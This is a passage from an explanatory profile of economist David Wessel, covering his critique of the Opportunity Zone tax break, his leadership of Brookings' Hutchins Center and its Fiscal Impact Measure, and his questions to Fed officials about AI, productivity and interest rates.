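| Tax on the original gain | $238,000, due at once | $202,300, due for 2026 |
| Amount invested | $762,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value after ten years | $1,524,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Tax on the growth | $181,356 | none |
| Left after all taxes | $1,342,644 | $1,797,700 |

The break leaves her about $455,000 better off. She has to pay the 2026 tax out of other money while the investment is tied up, and her advantage falls to roughly $420,000 after counting what that money could have earned.

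More than half of the benefit comes from the tax-free growth, so the break is worth most where property values rise fastest and much less in a struggling neighborhood where the investment only holds its value. The size of the break doesn't depend on whether anyone living nearby gets a job or a better home.

The timing also made the break look cheap. Congress judged the bill by its cost over the ten years ending in 2027. Within that period, the government appears to lose only $35,700 on this investor, because she pays most of the postponed tax before the period ends and the tax-free growth comes later. Official estimators put the whole program's ten-year cost at $1.6 billion. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used that figure to argue that the mistake was fairly small, but the figure leaves out the years when the largest part of the break takes effect.

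### Who used the zones

In May 2019 Wessel went to an opportunity zone convention at a Las Vegas casino resort, which he compared to a gold rush. By then there were 8,764 zones. The law had made 56 percent of the country's census tracts eligible, and governors could choose up to a quarter of those. Some of the choices were odd. Austin, Texas, asked for four zones and the state gave it 21. A quarter of New York State's zones were in Brooklyn. Some tracts qualified because the census counts students with no income as poor, and California at first chose the Stanford campus.

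Money went to condos, office towers and self-storage facilities, and to a Ritz-Carlton in Portland, Oregon. Wessel's clearest example of waste was also in Portland, where investors put up an office building without using the tax break and leased it to the local gas company. Because the building didn't yet have its certificate of occupancy, they could sell it to a Chicago fund whose clients then claimed the break, even though it hadn't helped get the building built. In Baltimore, Wessel thought officials had mostly chosen their zones well and had a capable coordinator to promote them, but the neighborhoods that most needed money got little.

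He also found people using the tax break as its supporters had hoped. Martin Muoto's company, SoLa Impact, was raising Opportunity Zone money for affordable housing in South Los Angeles. But Wessel objected that the law gave the same tax break to investors who did no such work.

Wessel acknowledged that these are anecdotes. A requirement to report more about the investments had dropped out of the bill because of the Senate's budget rules. The best early data came from economists with access to most of the funds' 2019 tax returns, who found that 84 percent of zones had received no money. Wessel said he would call the program a success if 80 or 90 percent of the money went to projects that really helped, and a failure if only 15 percent did, and he didn't think anyone yet knew which it was.

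Defenders of the zones argued that earlier programs for poor areas had failed because they imposed too much red tape on investors, so a looser program would attract far more money even if some of it was misdirected. They also pointed out that the zones were poorer on average than other places, as were many of the zones that received money. The Cato reviewer blamed Congress rather than the Treasury, because the law let governors choose any tract that met its criteria. Wessel partly agreed about the law, but he thought the looseness itself was the problem. He noted that Congress closely polices tax credits and food stamps for poor families, yet asked almost nothing of investors in the zones. He would have accepted less investment in return for more control over where it went.

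Later evidence has been mixed. Treasury economists found that by the end of 2020 money had reached nearly half the zones, so the 84 percent figure partly reflected how new the program was. Wessel and the economists Jiafeng Chen and Edward Glaeser compared house prices in the zones with prices in eligible areas that governors had not chosen. They found almost no difference, which suggests that buyers didn't expect the program to transform a neighborhood. Matthew Freedman, Shantanu Khanna and David Neumark found little or no early effect on residents' jobs, earnings or poverty.

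The best news for supporters is a 2025 estimate by the Economic Innovation Group that the zones led to roughly 300,000 additional homes over five years. The group helped create the program, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible because a tax break that favors real estate should increase construction. It is also consistent with the disappointing results on jobs and pay, since new apartments can ease a housing shortage without raising existing residents' incomes.

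Wessel predicted that the zones would survive because "government programs and tax breaks tend to persist" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2021). In July 2025 Trump signed a law making them permanent. Governors will draw a new map every ten years, and the first takes effect on January 1, 2027. A tract that qualifies by income must have a median family income no higher than 70 percent of the local or state level, down from 80 percent. Investors can postpone tax on their original gain for five years and then pay it on 90 percent of the gain, or 70 percent if they invest through a rural fund. Growth in the new investment is still tax-free after ten years.

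Under the new rules, the investor in the example would end up with $1,785,800, only about $12,000 less than before. The law meets two of Wessel's 2021 requests, for better reporting and a stricter choice of zones. He also wanted someone to certify that projects served the program's purpose, but investors still don't have to show that they do.

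## Directing the Hutchins Center since 2013

Brookings announced the Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy on December 4, 2013, with Wessel as its founding director. Wessel said that it was time to try something new. Glenn Hutchins, co-founder of the technology investment firm Silver Lake, gave $10 million through his family foundation. According to Brookings' *David Wessel Tapped to Lead Effort Looking at Tax and Budget Policy*, the money would cover the centre's running costs for five years and add to its endowment. While running the centre, Wessel wrote *Only the Rich Can Play*, which describes another wealthy investor, who paid for a think tank.

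The centre's stated mission is to improve fiscal and monetary policy and help the public understand both. It held its first event on January 16, 2014, on what central banks had learned from the Great Recession. The speakers, according to Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Watch*, included John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Bernanke, in his last weeks as Fed chairman, joked there that buying bonds to lower interest rates worked in practice but not in theory. His term ended on January 31, and on February 3 he joined Brookings and became affiliated with the centre, as Brookings (2014) announced.

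Wessel runs the center, but others do most of its economic research. Louise Sheiner, the policy director, worked at the Fed for about two decades and studies health spending and the federal budget. Brookings' *About the Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy* also lists Bernanke, his successor Janet Yellen, the former Fed vice chairman Donald Kohn and Nellie Liang, who was the first director of the Fed's financial stability division. Research assistants, many of them recent graduates, do much of the data work. Wessel works more like an editor. He chooses subjects, brings people together, questions them in public and helps make research readable to people outside the field.

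### Explainers, events and books

The centre emails a weekly newsletter, the Hutchins Roundup, with summaries of new research, a chart and a quotation. A series called The Hutchins Center Explains covers basic concepts and current disputes. The centre also publishes working papers and holds a yearly conference on state and local borrowing. Its online game, the Fiscal Ship, deals with the federal budget, the subject of Wessel's book *Red Ink*. Players try to put the budget on a sustainable course with policies that match their own values.

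Wessel edited two early volumes of the centre's research. *Central Banking after the Great Recession* (2014) grew out of the first event. *The $13 Trillion Question* (2015) is about how the government manages its debt, and one of its chapters shows why it is useful to study fiscal and monetary policy together. Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Joshua Rudolph and Lawrence Summers found that the Treasury had offset about a third of the effect of the Fed's bond purchases after the financial crisis. The Fed was buying long-term bonds to push long-term interest rates down, while the Treasury was selling more of them to lock in cheap borrowing.

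Fed officials often speak at the centre, and Wessel usually asks the questions. In February 2026 he asked Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, whether private data could replace official statistics. Jefferson replied that the two complement each other. Wessel then asked what would happen if the Bureau of Labor Statistics went away, and Jefferson said that "would be a very bad thing". Wessel, whose Brookings biography lists him as a member of the bureau's advisory committee of data users, had some stake in the answer.

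### How the Fiscal Impact Measure works

The centre's best-known economic work is the Fiscal Impact Measure, which estimates how much federal, state and local governments add to or subtract from economic growth. The federal deficit is a poor guide to this because it leaves out states and cities and doesn't distinguish between dollars that households save and dollars they spend.

Sheiner's team starts with what governments buy. A teacher's salary or a new ship counts directly in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Taxes and benefits affect GDP only when they change what people spend, and people take time to respond. Brookings' *Deriving the Fiscal Impact Measure* (2019) gives a formula for the resulting consumption in quarter *t*, which in slightly simplified notation is

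C(t) = Σⱼ Σᵢ m(j, i) × T(j, t − i).

T is the amount of a tax or benefit of kind *j* *i* quarters ago, and m is the share of it that shows up in spending now. Taxes reduce spending, so they count as negative. The sum covers three kinds of tax or benefit and goes back 11 quarters.

Suppose the government sends households $100 billion once, and they spend $40 billion of it in the first quarter and $20 billion in the second. The payment adds to growth in the first quarter. In the second it subtracts from growth, because spending has dropped by $20 billion, even though households are still spending more than they would have without the money. Pandemic relief followed this pattern. Fiscal policy added 13.9 percentage points to growth in the second quarter of 2020, according to Brookings' *A guide to the Hutchins Center Fiscal Impact Measure*, and became a drag later as the relief ran out.

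The team also compares fiscal policy with a neutral benchmark, in which government spending and taxes grow as fast as the economy's long-run potential. If government purchases are 17 percent of GDP and grow by 5 percent, official statistics show them adding 0.17 × 5 = 0.85 points to growth. If potential growth is 2 percent, the Fiscal Impact Measure shows 0.17 × (5 − 2) = 0.51 points.

Parry, Tan and Sheiner (2026) reported in *Hutchins Center Fiscal Impact Measure* that fiscal policy added 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Federal purchases added 0.5 points, state and local purchases subtracted 0.2, and everything else, including the 2025 tax cuts and tariffs, added about 0.1. They project that fiscal policy will subtract 0.7 points from growth in 2027. Nearly half of that drag comes from an assumption that equipment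 purchases spurred by two 2022 laws will decline, so 0.4 points is the safer estimate of the drag from taxes and spending alone.

These estimates can change a good deal. In *Federal, State and Local Fiscal Policy and the Economy*, Parry, Tan and Sheiner first put the second quarter of 2026 at minus 0.2 points, then later revised it upward because the government had been selling oil from its emergency reserve. Official accounts subtract those sales from federal purchases, although selling stored oil doesn't change what the country produces.

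A more basic limitation is that the measure counts only the first round of spending. If a newly hired teacher eats out more often and the waiter then buys a car, the car isn't included. The measure also excludes the Fed's response to higher government spending, which may be to raise interest rates. It is useful for seeing which way fiscal policy is pushing the economy, but it omits much of the interplay between fiscal and monetary policy that the centre set out to study.

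### The donor and the centre's independence

When Hutchins made the gift, he was vice chairman of Brookings's board, head of its fundraising campaign and a director of the New York Fed. He also joined the advisory council, which would help guide the centre's research agenda, according to Brookings's *Advisory Council Announced* (2014). Summers and Gregory Mankiw, both Harvard economists, co-chaired the council. The other members included Laurence Fink, who ran the investment company BlackRock; Ruth Porat, then finance chief of Morgan Stanley; and Bernanke and Paulson, two of the main characters of *In Fed We Trust*.

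Brookings says its scholars have the final word on their methods and conclusions, and its staff may not promote a donor's interests. Under its *Donor guidelines*, it reviews the terms of gifts, refuses proprietary research and does not let companies or governments give anonymously. It has published a list of donors since 1983.

Those are sensible rules, but Brookings enforces them itself, and in 2016 The New York Times questioned how well they worked. Its reporters cited internal memos and emails showing that staff had discussed the likely conclusions of some reports with donors before finishing the research. Truthdig's *Are Think Tanks as Independent as We Think?* summarized the investigation, which focused on Brookings's Metropolitan Policy Program, not the Hutchins Center. Brookings (2016) replied that independence was central to its reputation and that it had strong policies against conflicts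 of interest.

None of this is evidence that Hutchins changed a finding. A large initial gift may even give a donor less leverage than a grant the centre has to request every year. But the rules are better at protecting scholars' conclusions than at ensuring that someone asks awkward questions, and a donor who advises on the research agenda has some say in which questions scholars ask.

The centre's closeness to the Fed probably matters more. Many of its senior people made the decisions it studies, or worked for those who did, and its events depend on current officials agreeing to come. These ties give Wessel unusually well-informed colleagues, but they also make it harder to dismiss the old complaint about *In Fed We Trust*, that he saw the crisis as insiders did.

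### Wessel's questions about AI

In early 2026, Wessel publicly discussed artificial intelligence mainly in connection with an argument about interest rates. President Trump had chosen Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to be the next Fed chair. Warsh had written that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force", meaning that it would hold prices down by helping firms produce more with the same workers and equipment. If so, the Fed could keep interest rates lower without causing inflation.

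On January 30 Wessel discussed Kevin Warsh's nomination on NPR's *Morning Edition*. In the transcript, KVPR's *A longtime Federal Reserve watcher on Kevin Warsh's nomination* (2026), he notes that Warsh had worried about inflation as a Fed governor but had talked a lot about AI and faster growth while "auditioning for this job". Wessel wondered which approach Warsh would take in office. He didn't say whether he thought the argument about AI was right.

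On February 6, 2026, Wessel interviewed Jefferson at a conference on supply and inflation. Jefferson had said in his speech that excitement about AI was already adding to demand, through a boom in data centre construction, and could raise inflation before AI made the economy more productive. In the transcript, Brookings' *Supply-Side Factors and Inflation* (2026), Wessel began with the view that AI will let the economy supply more, so that "we can run the economy hotter". He then said Jefferson had made a really good point that people might instead expect the gains and spend more before they arrive. Wessel added that a rising stock market might have that effect by making people feel richer.

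He then asked Jefferson why faster productivity growth could lead the Fed to set higher rates instead of lower ones.

### Why faster growth can mean higher interest rates

The answer depends on the neutral rate, which is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Nobody can observe it directly. At this rate, the amount people want to save matches the amount businesses want to invest when the economy is running normally.

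Faster productivity growth affects both saving and investment. Workers who expect their pay to rise more quickly have less reason to save now, and some will borrow against their future income. Businesses expect higher returns from new machines and software, so they want to invest more. The interest rate that balances saving and investment therefore rises. If the Fed leaves its own rate unchanged, that rate encourages more spending than before.

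Jefferson said that productivity in the business sector had grown by 2.2 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. A common textbook model links growth to the neutral rate like this:

neutral rate = ρ + θ × growth.

The first term, ρ, is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. The second, θ, is larger when people care more about keeping their spending steady over time, because they then borrow more against future income. The extra 0.7 points of growth raise the neutral rate by θ × 0.7.

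Suppose the neutral rate was 1 percent before the pickup. The Fed's rate was about 3.6 percent in February 2026, or 1.6 percent after subtracting the Fed's 2 percent inflation target.

| θ | New neutral rate | Fed's rate compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of growth | 1.0 percent | 0.6 points above |
| 0.5 | 1.35 percent | 0.25 points above |
| 1 | 1.7 percent | 0.1 points below |
| 2 | 2.4 percent | 0.8 points below |

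The Fed's interest rate is the same throughout the table, but it gently slows the economy at the top and stimulates it at the bottom.

The calculation is only an illustration, and the real effect may well be smaller. Jefferson said some of the pickup might come from one-time changes, such as firms adopting labor-saving technology when workers were scarce early in the pandemic, and households won't plan around growth they expect to end. He also said the neutral rate might rise only temporarily. In a 2015 Hutchins Center working paper, James Hamilton and three colleagues found only a weak historical link between growth and interest rates.

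Jefferson pointed out that pay can grow 2 percentage points faster than productivity and still be consistent with the Fed's inflation target. That is 3.5 percent a year at the old rate of productivity growth and 4.2 percent at the new one. The Fed would therefore have less reason to worry about fast-rising wages, which supports the case for lower rates.

Which effect matters more depends partly on whether people see the boom coming. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, used the 1990s as an example, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). In 1995 few people had noticed that productivity was improving, so supply could grow faster than demand and the Fed had room for lower rates. By 1999 people were celebrating the boom and share prices reflected it, so the Fed had more reason to worry about inflation. Davis and Wessel published *Prosperity*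 between those two dates and worried mostly that the Fed might raise rates too soon, whereas in 2026 Wessel was asking about the opposite danger.

### His staff's summaries and his own views

The Roundup, which reports other people's research, has also covered AI. Ahmad, Loa and Wessel (2026), in *Hutchins Roundup*, summarized work by Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, who thinks AI could push both inflation and the neutral rate up or down. Lenzu also describes a scenario in which productivity temporarily falls while firms learn to use AI, but share prices soar anyway. Interest rates alone might not be able to deal with both problems, Lenzu argues.

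The April 16, 2026, edition of *Hutchins Roundup*, written by Loa, Parry and colleagues rather than Wessel, covers a survey by Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and co-authors. They asked economists what would happen if AI came to outperform people at most mental tasks and robots did the same at most physical ones. In that scenario, the economists expected growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, a high but not unprecedented rate, with only 55 percent of adults in the labor force and the richest tenth of households holding 80 percent of all wealth.

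In these remarks and summaries, Wessel doesn't forecast what AI will do to jobs or growth, or say how dangerous he thinks it might be. His clearest position, which he put as a question, is that faster productivity growth doesn't automatically justify lower interest rates. He often comments on the economy on NPR, on Bluesky and in the podcast *Wessel's Economic Update*, so he may well have said more elsewhere.

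### AI in the productivity figures so far

An audience member at the February event asked Jefferson how much of the productivity growth came from AI. Jefferson said he didn't know, and mentioned the many new businesses started since the pandemic, especially in technology, as another cause.

In a later and closer study, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Fed economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on national productivity growth appeared small so far and that the pickup probably had older causes. Adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs were also small and mixed, though there were some signs of an effect on people early in their careers. The economists still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

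The timing supports them, because productivity growth took off before most companies had adopted AI. Growth averaged about 2.4 percent a year over three recent years, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. By the third quarter of 2025, the faster growth that Jefferson described had made output per hour about 4 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* cites an estimate that workers used AI in between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of their hours in late 2024. If AI made those hours a fifth more productive, it raised output per hour by between 0.3 and 1.1 percent in total, or about a quarter of the gain at most. People have used AI more since then, so the calculation is a better guide to how the pickup began than to what AI is adding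 now.

The effect on demand is easier to see. Investment in computing equipment, software and research was adding about one percentage point to growth by early 2026, according to Money and Banking, nearly as much as at the peak in 1999. That figure includes much spending unrelated to AI. But Carollo and colleagues found that prices had jumped for memory chips and other things data centres need, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, were large enough to raise overall inflation. So far, this looks more like the possibility Wessel raised with Jefferson than the one Warsh was counting on.

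It could change quickly. The gains from AI may be slow to arrive, as electricity's were, and most of the Fed economists' analysis dates from June 2026. Waiting for proof is also risky, because if AI does raise growth permanently, the Fed could spend years holding back an economy that has room to expand. Money and Banking, one of whose writers sat on the Hutchins Center's first advisory council, compared early estimates of how far the economy was from its potential with later ones. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and the early estimates were too pessimistic for 12 years in a row.

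James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute expects AI to bring productivity gains. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution* (2026), he wrote that the Fed economists' findings were no surprise and that businesses will be eager to report gains once their spending on AI pays off. Earlier that year, companies were telling Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, that they hadn't seen those gains yet.
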